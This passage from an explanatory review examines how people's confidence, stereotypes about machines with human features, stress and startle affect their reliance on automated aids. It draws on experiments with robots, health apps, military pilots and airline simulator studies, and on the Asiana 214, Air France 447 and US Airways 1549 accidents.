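| 80% | 80% | Ignores the aid | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | Follows the aid | 70% |

Overconfidence lowers the weaker person's accuracy by 20 points, and self-doubt lowers the stronger person's by 10. If the aid were right 90% of the time, both people should follow it, so self-doubt would not reduce accuracy on average, while the overconfident person might lose 40 points. As aids improve, then, overconfidence becomes the more harmful mistake for average accuracy.

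*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found some of this pattern in an experiment where 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with an AI's help. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little, which lowered the pair's accuracy. Those who underestimated themselves did better and relied on the AI more appropriately.

This result isn't a reason for trainers to make people doubt themselves. It depends on the AI being good enough to justify the extra reliance, and people who underestimate themselves have no special ability to notice when it isn't. Correcting people's view of themselves can also backfire. A tutorial that showed people their real performance helped those who had overestimated it, but those who had underestimated it then used the AI less well. He et al. suggest that learning they were better than they had thought gave this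 second group the illusion that they were better than the AI.

General confidence is also a crude guide to when to rely on automation, because a person's ability varies from case to case. A doctor may be better than an AI at recognising a common infection and worse at spotting a rare one. If she feels equally unsure about both, she will follow the AI's mistakes on the common one, and if she feels equally sure, she will miss out on its help with the rare one. She would benefit from the kind of self-knowledge that Reyes and colleagues measured, which is the ability to feel less certain when she is more likely to be wrong.

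Deferring to automation can also be sensible on a single flight but harmful over a year. A pilot who leaves every approach to the autopilot because she doubts her manual flying gets less practice, which makes her doubts more justified. The 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 in San Francisco drew wide attention to this concern. A trainee can fly the approach by hand in a simulator while an instructor watches, at no risk to passengers. The same pilot may be right to leave the autopilot on during a difficult night flight with a full aircraft.

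## Do stereotypes distort trust in automation under stress?

Designers often give automated aids a human voice, name or face. People may then expect of the aid what they expect of a man, a woman or an older person, whatever its record. If stress makes people fall back on such expectations, a frightened operator could trust an aid too much or too little because of how it looks or sounds. The argument needs three things to be true:

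- People apply social stereotypes to machines with human features.
- Stress or mental load makes people use stereotypes more.
- The trust that results doesn't match how reliable the machine is.

People seem to stereotype machines, at least when they judge which jobs machines are suited to. The evidence on stress and load comes from research on how people judge other people, and it is mixed.

### Male and female machines

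Nass, Steuer and Tauber ran one of the first tests in 1994, which Pak (2015) describes in *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance*. A computer taught people about a stereotypically female subject (love and relationships) or a stereotypically male one (computers and technology). People rated the computer as a better teacher when its gender matched the subject.

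A 2003 experiment by E. J. Lee came closer to measuring reliance. People answered hard trivia questions on stereotypically male or female topics, saw a male or female computer character's answer, and could then change their own. More of them switched to the character's answer when its gender matched the topic.

More recent results are weaker. Grassini and Guidi (2026) showed each participant a picture of either a masculine or a feminine robot and analysed the answers of 314 people. Participants rated the masculine robot as more suitable for stereotypically male tasks such as repairing a bike or guarding a home (4.8 against 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7). They rated the two robots about equally for stereotypically female tasks such as caring for a child. The robot's gender had no reliable effect on a combined score for whether people would trust it, like to interact with it and accept its help.

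So people can think a robot looks wrong for a job without trusting it less in general. But the trust questions did not mention a particular job, and a stereotype may affect trust only when people associate the job with men or women. The pictures also differed in more than gender. The masculine robot had broad shoulders, which might reasonably suggest strength, and the feminine one had pink accents.

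Pictures may also exaggerate the effect. In 2015, Rea, Wang and Young had people interact with a real robot and found that gender stereotypes had little or no effect on how participants judged it.

### When people know what the machine can do

Stereotypes are most useful to people who have no other information, and Dufour and Ehrwein Nihan (2016), in *Do Robots Need to Be Stereotyped?*, tested whether technical information displaces them. At a Swiss engineering school's open day, 121 visitors rated from 1 to 7 how far a robot could be used for light car repairs, such as changing spark plugs, and heavy ones, such as changing a motor. Some visitors saw a male version called Christian and others a female version called Christine. The description gave the robot's maximum lift as 15 kg or 150 kg, or gave no figure.

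| Stated lifting strength | Work | Christine | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | Light | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| None given | Heavy | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 150 kg | Light | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 150 kg | Heavy | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 15 kg | Light | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 15 kg | Heavy | 3.1 | 4.5 |

Visitors clearly preferred Christian when they were given no figure. When the robot was strong enough for the work, they showed no reliable preference. The preference returned when the robot was too weak.

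The last row shows that visitors rightly rated Christine much lower for heavy work when she could lift only 15 kg than when she could lift 150 kg, but rated Christian almost the same either way (4.5 and 4.6). The stereotype seems to have made people overlook a male robot's weakness, a problem designers would miss if they worried only about people underrating female machines.

The evidence that sufficient strength removes the stereotype is weaker than it looks in the table. Only about 20 people read each version of the description. For the 15 kg robot, the difference between the gender gaps for light and heavy work just missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). Dufour and Ehrwein Nihan also kept only visitors who later remembered the robot's gender and lifting strength correctly. This excluded people who had barely noticed the strength figure and so had the most reason to go by the robot's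 gender. An operator under pressure may be more like them than like the visitors who remembered.

### The diabetes adviser

Pak, McLaughlin and Bass (2014) varied age as well as gender and asked directly about trust. Their participants were 60 students with an average age of 19 and 47 older adults with an average age of 73. Each imagined they had just been diagnosed with diabetes and read 24 short scenarios. In each, a smartphone app gave advice through a pictured health-care provider, who was a young woman, a young man, an older woman or an older man. The screen also showed the app's past reliability as 45%, 70% or 95%. Participants rated their trust in the app from 1 to 7.

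Reliability mattered most, but the picture also made a difference:

- Participants trusted the young man more than the young woman only when the app was 45% reliable.
- They trusted the older man more than the older woman only when it was 70% reliable.
- The students trusted older agents more than young ones when reliability was 45%. The older adults showed no reliable preference for either age at any level.

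That last result is evidence against a simple rule that people trust machines like themselves. The participants' own gender also made no reliable difference to their trust.

The coefficients in the article allow a rough reconstruction of the average ratings:

| Pictured agent | 45% reliable | 70% reliable | 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Young man | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
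| Older woman | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Older man | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

These figures are a statistical model's predictions, not raw averages, and the model assumes that trust rises in a straight line with reliability. The largest gender gap is about 0.7 points, while raising reliability from 45% to 95% adds about 1.6 points on average. The article gives an effect size of 0.2 for the gap between the young agents, which would be large, but the test result printed beside it implies about 0.02. The 0.2 is probably a misprint, and the smaller value fits the table better.

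For the older agents, the model predicts a gap of about 0.3 points at every level of reliability. The gap may therefore have been found only at 70% because the gaps at 45% and 95% fell short of statistical significance. But a straight-line model would also miss a gap that was really larger at 70%, so the reconstruction can't show which explanation is right.

Pak and colleagues predicted that stereotypes would matter only when the app's reliability was ambiguous, not when it was clearly good or clearly bad. They treat both 45% and 70% reliability as ambiguous, so they count the results as support. But they also call 45% "catastrophically low", and an app that is wrong more often than right is not ambiguous. If 45% counts as clearly bad, only the result for the older agents fits the prediction.

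The car-repair experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that people judge a female machine more harshly than a male one for a poor record. This would fit the results for both the young agents at 45% and the robots that were too weak for heavy work. It fits the results for the older agents less well, since participants showed no reliable gender gap when those agents were at their worst.

It is also unclear whether stereotypes caused these gaps. The researchers did not measure participants' beliefs about doctors, because asking might have influenced the ratings. They cite a 2006 study by Shah and Ogden in which people expected young female doctors to have better technical skills than older doctors of either sex, which seems at odds with the low trust in the young woman at 45%. Participants also saw only four agents, so if one face happened to look less trustworthy than another, the difference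 would look like an effect of age or gender.

### Does the trust misjudge the machine?

The diabetes experiment shows that appearance distorts trust, in the sense that participants trusted one of two equally reliable apps more, so their trust can't have matched reliability for both. The experiment can't show which app they misjudged, because there is no standard for what rating from 1 to 7 a 45% reliable app deserves. Participants may have trusted the young man too much, the young woman too little, or both agents too much.

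Pak advises designers to use a young male agent when users must keep a high level of trust in imperfect automation. He bases this partly on the steep fall in trust in the young female agent at 45% reliability. But a steep fall is a sensible response to an app that is usually wrong. An agent that keeps people's trust despite such low reliability could encourage them to follow bad advice.

Participants only read about the app's past reliability and never saw it make a mistake, because its advice was correct in every scenario. They rated how likely they would be to follow the advice rather than acting on it. These ratings matched their trust ratings so closely (a correlation of 0.83) that the researchers analysed only trust. But two ratings made one after the other on the same screen tend to agree, and people's actions may differ from both.

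A 2004 experiment by Parasuraman and Miller came closer to real use. People diagnosed aircraft engine faults with an automated aid that was either polite or rude and gave correct advice 60% or 80% of the time. They trusted the polite 60% aid as much as the rude 80% one. They also diagnosed the faults equally well with both, so misplaced trust did not necessarily lead to worse results. The experiment tested manners rather than stereotypes, but it shows that a social cue can strongly affect trust in a machine even when its reliability is unchanged.

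### Mental load and stereotypes of people

The main support for the idea that pressure brings out stereotypes comes from research on how people judge each other. In 1991, Gilbert and Hixon divided stereotyping into two steps. A stereotype first has to come to mind (activation), and the person then has to use it in a judgement (application).

In the first experiment, students watched a video of an Asian or a white woman holding up cards with incomplete words. A fragment such as S_Y could become "shy", which fits a stereotype of Asian women, or "sky", which doesn't. Students who saw the Asian woman produced more of the stereotypical words, unless they had to keep an eight-digit number in mind. In a second experiment, when the stereotype had already come to mind, students who were kept busy used it more in judging the woman.

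Mental load can therefore weaken or strengthen stereotyping, depending on when it arrives. Suppose an automated aid speaks for the first time in a woman's voice, in the middle of an emergency. An overloaded operator may hardly register the voice, so no stereotype comes to mind. If she has worked with the voice for months, the stereotype may already be active, and the same load could make her apply it more. (No one in these experiments was judging a machine, so this is only an analogy.)

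Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen (1994) showed that stereotypes can save a busy person effort, which they can then use on another task. People formed impressions of several characters from lists of traits while listening to a recording about Indonesia. Some also saw a label for each character, such as "doctor" or "skinhead". Those who saw labels remembered more of the traits that fitted the label and also learned more from the recording.

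In 1998, Spencer, Fein and colleagues again found that busy people did not activate a stereotype under ordinary conditions, but that those who had just received discouraging feedback about their own ability did. This suggests that load and threat together might bring a stereotype to mind when load alone would not. The result is relevant to stress because a threat to self-image is closer to acute stress than remembering a number is. All this evidence comes from a few laboratory experiments in the 1990s, and large preregistered replications would make it more convincing.

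### Stress is not the same as load

*Selective attention improves under stress* reports a series of experiments that tested whether stress simply uses up mental capacity. Stressed people became better at concentrating on what matters and ignoring the rest. If stress only used up capacity, they should have become worse at this, and stress should affect stereotyping in the same way as holding a number in mind. A stressed operator might instead pay less attention to an aid's face or voice and more to its advice, which would weaken the effect of stereotypes.

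Those experiments conflict with the pooled results of Shields and colleagues, who found that stress made people slightly worse at ignoring irrelevant information. Researchers have not yet explained the difference, so stress could plausibly make an operator either more or less likely to notice that an aid has a young woman's face.

In another experiment, a physical stressor raised people's cortisol and made them explain other people's everyday behaviour more by character and less by circumstances. It also made them judge others more negatively. If people judge machines in the same way, a stressed operator might blame an aid for a mistake caused by an iced-up sensor, and then trust the aid too little. But this would happen whether or not the aid had a human face, so it isn't evidence that stereotypes distort trust.

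Personality may also decide which way stress pushes. Friedland and colleagues (1999) studied stress and stereotypical judgements together with people's tolerance of ambiguity. In the same year, *The need and ability to achieve cognitive structuring* (1999) reported four studies of how stress affects cognitive structuring, which means fitting information into ready-made categories such as stereotypes. The effect depended on how much people needed this kind of order and how able they were to think in the way they preferred:

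| | Strong need for order | Weak need for order |
|---|---|---|
| Able to think as they prefer | Stress increased structuring | Stress reduced structuring |
| Less able to | Stress reduced structuring | Stress increased structuring |

If stereotyping of machines follows this pattern, an experiment that averages across all participants could find no effect of stress even if stress changed most people's judgements. We also couldn't assume that a particular operator would stereotype more when frightened.

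### Beliefs about machines in general

People hold general beliefs even about automated aids that have no face. Some expect computers to be accurate, and others expect them to fail when it matters. These beliefs work much like stereotypes when people apply them to a particular machine without considering its record. In 2012, Merritt, Heimbaugh and LaChapell found that people's unconscious attitudes to automation affected their trust in a particular system more than their stated attitudes did, but only when the system's reliability was uncertain.

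In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) studied beliefs of this kind in French military aviation. They compared 37 student pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators, all men. In a simulated attack close to friendly troops, each participant saw two satellite images of different places. One came from a soldier on the ground who guides aircraft to their targets, and the other from an AI-equipped drone. The participant had five seconds to choose the image that showed the enemy target.

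Both images fitted the description of the target, and the researchers had matched them so that neither was the more obvious choice. The only good reason to prefer one was therefore the stated reliability of its source, which was 20, 50, 70 or 90%. Each man made 64 choices.

| Source with the higher stated reliability | Students chose the soldier | Operational crew chose the soldier |
|---|---|---|
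| The soldier | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| The AI | 37% | 28% |

Both groups mostly followed the more reliable source. When the sources were equally reliable, the operational crew clearly preferred the soldier. The students also tended to prefer the soldier, but their preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and neither was the difference between the groups (p = 0.08).

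Marchand and colleagues had expected older and more experienced crew to favour the AI, because earlier studies had found more automation bias among such people, but the crew favoured the soldier. This preference did no harm when the sources were equally reliable, but both groups were also less willing to follow the more reliable source when it was the AI. The operational crew chose the less reliable source 28% of the time when it was the soldier and 11% of the time when it was the AI.

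The preference may come more from experience than from prejudice. The operational crew had flown real missions of this kind, while the students knew them only in theory. Someone who has worked with such soldiers may believe that those soldiers understand where friendly troops are in a way a reliability figure doesn't capture. The crew were also 14 years older on average, so the experiment can't separate the effects of age and experience.

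Other experiments with a human and an automated adviser have given different results. In 2012, Lyons and Stokes tested 40 people from an air base, with an average age of 36, and found that they turned to automation more as risk rose. In 2016, Pearson and colleagues tested 126 students with an average age of 19 and found no difference between the human and the automated adviser. Merritt and colleagues found in 2015 that people favoured the automation at first and moved towards the human as they gained experience of both. So we can't assume that people under pressure all fall back on the same belief about machines.

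The pilots' experiment can't show how pressure affects these beliefs, because everyone had the same five-second limit. The researchers chose that limit to create strong time pressure, but they did not measure stress. The men might have preferred the soldier just as much with a minute to decide.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested whether a machine's apparent age or gender affects whether people under stress follow its advice. The claim that stereotypes distort reliance on automation under stress is therefore an inference from separate findings about machines, mental load and people.

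To show that stress strengthens the effect of stereotypes, researchers would need to find that it widens the gap in reliance between two equally reliable aids. For example, calm operators might follow a male-voiced aid in 60% of disagreements and an otherwise identical female-voiced one in 55%. If stress raised these figures to 70% and 65%, operators would be relying more on both aids, but the stereotype would have no more influence than before. Evidence for the claim would require a wider gap, such as 70% and 55%.

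Such a change would be hard to detect. The gender gaps in the diabetes experiment were small even though each person made 24 judgements, and an experiment on stress would have to measure how much stress changes a gap of that size. It would also need several voices or faces of each kind, so that one unappealing face could not produce the result, and operators who had learned the aid's reliability by using it. In the experiments on pictured robots and apps, people had little to go on except a picture and a line of text. An operator who has watched an aid succeed and fail for a year knows much more about it, and may rely less on a stereotype even under stress.

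## What do simulator studies and accident reports show about pilots?

Airline pilots use their automated aids on nearly every flight, so they know them much better than most participants in the experiments described so far knew theirs. Researchers can safely study pilots in realistic simulated emergencies, and accident reports describe what crews did in real ones. This evidence shows that pilots check less when hurried and that startle can briefly disrupt them. It is much harder to tell whether stress makes pilots rely more on automation.

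### A fire warning without a fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment with 25 pilots of modern airliners, whose cockpits show most information on computer screens. During simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to carry out an instruction, and the pilots had to notice this for themselves. On one flight, it also displayed an engine fire message, although the other engine indications were normal.

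Every pilot who responded to the fire message shut down the healthy engine. Yet the pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough by itself to diagnose a fire, and that reducing the engine's thrust would be safer than shutting it down. When they later described their decisions, about two-thirds remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

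Shutting down the engine was an automation error, but not necessarily a foolish gamble. If p is the chance that the fire is real, shutting down is better than doing nothing when

p > cost of a needless shutdown / (cost of a needless shutdown + cost of ignoring a fire)

If ignoring a real fire is 49 times as bad as a needless shutdown, a pilot should shut down the engine whenever the chance of fire exceeds 2%. The false memories are stronger evidence of a problem, because a pilot who believes she saw a second sign of fire will think she checked the warning and will have no reason to check more carefully next time.

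Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots to expect to justify their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This finding came from an unplanned analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

A related experiment shows how much an aid can change what people notice. In *Automation*, a report from the same research programme, Skitka describes how 80 students did tasks modelled on flying, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right.

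| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events that the aid handled wrongly | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figures for the 12 events follow from the published averages.)

The aid improved the students' total score but made them much worse on the events where it failed. On average, they missed 2.4 of the six events it didn't announce, compared with 0.2 without the aid, and followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. The aid would have done more harm than good if errors on these 12 events had been about twice as serious as errors on the others.

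The students also estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can underestimate an aid's reliability and still fail to check it.

The experiments show that pilots and students can over-rely on automation even when nobody has deliberately frightened them. They do not show an effect of stress, because they compared people with and without an aid, or with and without accountability, rather than frightened people with calm ones.

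### What pilots check when they are hurried

Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested the effects of time pressure. They gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios in which something had gone wrong. The pilots could call up information before diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do.

Time pressure strongly reduced how much information the pilots looked at and how accurate their diagnoses were. It did more harm when some of the information conflicted with the rest. Hurried students choosing between gambles also looked at less information, but these pilots were professionals.

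The researchers also varied whether the first information about the problem came from an automated system or another source. They expected the source to matter, but it didn't affect the pilots' search, accuracy or confidence. Time pressure made the pilots less thorough, but there was no sign that they gave special weight to automation. This is consistent with the engine-fire result, because pilots can trust a computer too readily even if they trust a colleague just as much.

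Pilots who looked at less information were more confident in their diagnoses, but their confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Confidence may have led them to stop searching sooner, or they may have become confident because they stopped before finding facts that would have raised doubts. Either way, a captain can't safely judge a rushed diagnosis by how confident the first officer sounds.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, explains why checking the displays matters so much in a modern cockpit. A pilot looking out of the window can often judge from experience when to start descending, because the view "looks right". But a number on a screen may mean different things depending on the automation's mode, so the pilot has to compare it with the other displays and check that they are consistent.

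Mosier's main example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. Investigators believe the pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a mode that controlled vertical speed, so the setting "-33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

The difference is large. At an illustrative speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet per minute over the ground. A 3.3-degree descent then takes it down by

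14,200 × tan(3.3°) ≈ 820 feet per minute

The pilots had commanded about four times that rate. Comparing the vertical speed with the intended angle could have revealed the mismatch, but the control panel showed the two digits the pilots expected.

Mosier argues that pilots need deliberate analysis for this kind of check and can't rely on intuition. If so, a deadline should be especially harmful in an automated cockpit, because it leaves less time for that analysis. Experienced pilots may also learn to recognise common combinations of settings at a glance, much as fire officers recognise common types of fire. But displays can agree and still be wrong, because a single faulty sensor may supply several of them.

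### Startled just before a decision

Pilots may have only seconds to decide near the ground. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) describes a simulator experiment that startled 18 pilots during an approach to land in cloud. On such an approach, a pilot descends to a set height, the decision altitude, and must climb away if she can't see enough of the runway to land. The cloud reached 100 feet below that height, so the correct decision was to climb away.

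The startling event came 40 feet above the decision altitude, where pilots must decide whether to land. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet per minute, they would reach that altitude in about three and a half seconds. Five pilots performed normally, six reacted slightly late and seven performed very poorly. Three pilots kept descending to less than 100 feet above the ground, and two continued to land from severely unstable approaches.

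Seven of 18 pilots is 39%, but with so few pilots the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. The poor performers also include pilots who climbed away immediately. Martin and colleagues call this impulsive, but the weather required these pilots to climb away anyway. Climbing away a few seconds early wastes some fuel, which is much less serious than continuing a descent that may end in hitting the ground.

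Earlier experiments found that a severe startle can impair thinking and hand control for up to 30 seconds. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute loses 350 feet in that time, which is more than its height above the ground at many decision altitudes. The same impairment matters much less to a crew at 35,000 feet, as long as nobody makes a large control movement.

Martin and colleagues also interviewed airline pilots about real emergencies. The pilots reported some denial, a brief refusal to accept what was happening, in 15 of 45 events. One pilot described a captain who froze during a steep descent towards an apartment building and did not respond even when the first officer hit him. The captain recovered when he saw the building and narrowly avoided it. Such accounts show that trained pilots can freeze, but not how often, because they come from volunteers recalling dramatic events.

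*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that separates startle from surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator. As they flew, they heard numbers through a headset and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After each scenario, they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5 on questionnaires.

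Each extra point of startle went with responses that were 49 milliseconds slower, after the researchers accounted for surprise and for differences between pilots and scenarios. Surprise had no reliable effect. The average results for five of the scenarios help to put the effect of startle in proportion:

| Scenario | Startle | Surprise | Extra response time, in seconds | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
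|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Main flight display goes blank | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 | 2 |
| False stall warning | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 | 10 |
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 | 30 |

(The last two columns compare each scenario with the same number task on the runway.)

The work an emergency creates may disrupt pilots more than the shock of it. The lightning strike startled pilots most, but over the next 28 seconds they were on average no slower than during a normal take-off. The difference between the lowest and highest startle ratings, 1 and 5, corresponded to a slowdown of only about 0.2 seconds. The engine failure was less startling, but it occupied pilots' attention for much longer because they had to counteract the aircraft's roll and turn.

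The slower responses may also not have been a failure. The researchers had told the pilots to put flying first, so a pilot who ignored a few numbers while she controlled the aircraft was doing the right thing. The pilots rated their startle after each scenario, and those who had struggled may have remembered feeling more startled. Because the pilots flew by hand, the experiment can't show whether startle changes how much they rely on an autopilot.

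### Anxiety, experience and reflection

If emergencies affect some pilots more than others, airlines might be able to identify those who need extra training. In the news report *Personality traits shape how pilots react to simulated in-flight crises* (February 2026), Petrova suggested that personality predicts pilots' stress better than experience does. The report covered *The Effect of Personality Traits and Flight Experience* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on 89 airline pilots from four earlier simulator experiments.

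The pilots faced events such as an engine failure, a false stall warning, and cargo that broke loose and shifted towards the tail. Those with higher trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to see situations as threatening, reported more stress. The correlation was 0.33 among the 69 pilots who took the anxiety questionnaire, so anxiety accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their stress ratings. Flight hours were not reliably related to stress, startle, surprise or workload.

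The link with anxiety is plausible, and the researchers had predicted it. But it was one of 16 correlations they tested between pilots' characteristics and responses, and they did not correct for the number of tests. A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.005, which would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a strict correction. The pilots were also much less anxious than the general population, which makes the influence of anxiety harder to detect.

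Experience may still help. Most of the pilots had little experience of the small propeller aircraft in the simulator, so thousands of hours in large jets may have helped them less than usual. The pilots also rated only how they felt. In the 2026 experiment, the emergencies slowed older and more experienced pilots less, with a correlation of about −0.6. An experienced pilot may feel just as stressed as a new one but still have more attention to spare.

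A larger study, *Examining flight time, cognitive reflection, workload, stress and metacognition* (Mohan, Simonovic and colleagues, 2024), measured the quality of decisions made by 104 pilots from one airline during their regular simulator training. After take-off from Bogotá, they lost some of their instruments in one scenario and an engine in the other. Each time, they had to choose whether to continue to Miami, divert or return. Examiners graded their decisions from 1 to 5.

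Afterwards, the pilots took a longer version of the cognitive reflection test, the set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Pilots who did better on the puzzles tended to make better decisions (a correlation of 0.26). More flight time was associated with better decisions among pilots with low scores, but not among those with high scores. Experience may make up for a weaker habit of questioning first impressions.

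The researchers say in the abstract that they could explain 56% of the variation in decisions, but their results table gives 27%. Flight time was no longer a statistically significant predictor once they accounted for the puzzles and workload. Another predictor, how well the pilots thought they had performed, is hardly a cause of good decisions, because pilots who had just made them had reason to think they had done well. The pilots flew in pairs, so two grades from the same crew were probably similar, but the researchers treated them as independent.

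Mohan and colleagues gave pilots a questionnaire about stress in everyday life before the simulation. The stress scores did not predict the examiners' grades (a correlation of −0.03), but this is little evidence about the effects of acute stress. Pilots who felt more hurried during the scenarios received lower grades (−0.32), although this link was no longer reliable when the researchers included the other predictors. Feeling hurried may have led to poor decisions, or pilots may have felt hurried because poor decisions left them with less time.

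### 212 errors in twelve accidents

Simulator pilots know that they will survive. To study pilots who did not, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a NASA review, examined 12 major airline accidents. They chose accidents with different aircraft and situations, and identified 212 errors by the crews, an average of nearly 18 per accident. They sorted these into eight categories:

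- misunderstanding or misjudging the situation
- managing competing tasks poorly
- forgetting a required action
- communicating badly
- carrying out a task incorrectly
- making a poor decision
- moving a control incorrectly
- failing to get information.

Only one of the eight is about decisions. A pilot who forgets to extend the flaps because she is talking to air traffic control has had a lapse of memory rather than chosen the worse of two options. Dismukes and colleagues explain many of these errors through anxiety, which disrupts attention and working memory. Their explanation fits the pooled experiments on stress and working memory.

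However, they say they could not separate the effects of stress from those of high workload, time pressure, uncertainty and lack of practice. They argue only that stressful conditions made the errors more likely, and that crews in emergencies usually face several of these difficulties at once. That position is reasonable for designing a checklist, which has to work under all of these conditions, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to give crews a calmer warning or an earlier one.

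The count of 18 errors per accident also needs a comparison. Crews make mistakes on flights that land safely too, but investigators don't search those flights as thoroughly. Without a similar count for emergencies that ended well, we can't tell how many of the 212 errors are typical of accidents.

### Asiana 214: an uneasy pilot and a silent autothrottle

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

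The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent mainly by eye. The captain at the controls was an experienced pilot but had flown the 777 for less than 45 hours, and an instructor sat beside him. The captain told investigators that he found this kind of approach very stressful.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected an automatic mode to bring it down faster. But the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the automation started a climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally controls the engines to hold a chosen speed, but in that mode it stopped doing so when he moved the levers by hand.

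The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow. It did nothing, and the speed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103. The crew tried to climb away at less than 100 feet above the ground, too late to avoid the crash.

The captain relied on the autothrottle because he misunderstood it, and a calm pilot with the same misunderstanding could have made the same mistake. His unease fits the rule that people turn to automation when they trust it more than themselves, but he had switched the autopilot off and was flying by hand, so he did not hand over the task that worried him.

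The NTSB also blamed the crew's poor monitoring, gaps in the captain's training, inadequate supervision, fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training did not explain well enough. Stress may have left the captain with less attention for the speed display, but the investigation could not measure how much. His unease also does not explain why the rest of the crew failed to notice the falling speed in time.

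### Air France 447: control returned without warning

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. Two co-pilots were in the cockpit while the captain rested. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, and all 228 people on board died.

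The French investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the events from the flight recorders. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot said that the aircraft had stalled, and the pilot at the controls mostly kept the nose up, although pilots need to lower it to recover from a stall. Valid speed readings had returned within about a minute of the first failure.

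The BEA concluded that startle played a major part in the first, excessive control movements. This is consistent with the 30 seconds of impairment reported in experiments. Startle explains the next four minutes less well, because the greater problem by then seems to have been that the crew never understood what was happening.

During the emergency, the pilots failed to act on a correct stall warning, which is closer to disuse of automation than to simple over-reliance on it. They had some reason to be confused, because the warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data, and started again when the nose came down. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could set off the alarm. The BEA also thought that the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, might have encouraged the pilot to keep pulling up, so the crew may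 have been following that display while ignoring the stall warning.

Reliance on automation before the emergency may have mattered more. Crews rarely flew by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently, and the co-pilots had not practised dealing with unreliable airspeed there. When the automation could no longer fly the aircraft, the pilots had to take over a difficult task without warning or recent practice.

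### US Airways 1549: good decisions under pressure

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese less than two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost almost all thrust. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

Mohan and colleagues cite the landing as a success for recognition-primed decision-making, in which an expert considers one familiar action at a time. They contrast it with the 1989 crash of a Boeing 737 near Kegworth, England, which killed 47 people. The crew misidentified the problem and shut down the working engine. The smoke and vibration had eased after they throttled that engine back, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis.

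Sullenberger decided quickly to land on the river, but he first considered returning to LaGuardia and then asked about an airport in New Jersey. He rejected both because he thought he could not reach them. In the NTSB's simulator tests, some pilots who turned back immediately after the bird strike reached a runway, but a test with a 35-second delay ended in a crash. Since a real crew needs time to work out what has happened, landing on the river was a sensible choice.

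He also started the aircraft's small auxiliary engine early, which kept its electrical systems running. The crew could finish only part of the checklist for losing both engines, because Airbus had written it for a failure at high altitude, where pilots would have much more time. They concentrated on the landing.

Sullenberger let the speed fall below his target on the final approach, which the NTSB attributed partly to stress and overload. The aircraft's automatic protections prevented a stall even when he pulled the control all the way back just before touchdown. So the flight is also an example of useful reliance on automation, in which the pilot chose where to land and the computers limited the harm from his mistake.

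### Why accident reports can't settle the question

Flight recorders log a pilot's control movements to within a fraction of a second, but they don't measure stress. Investigators have to infer it from the pilot's voice, his actions or, if he survives, what he says afterwards. This reasoning becomes circular if they infer stress from a strange mistake and then use that mistake as evidence that stress causes strange mistakes.

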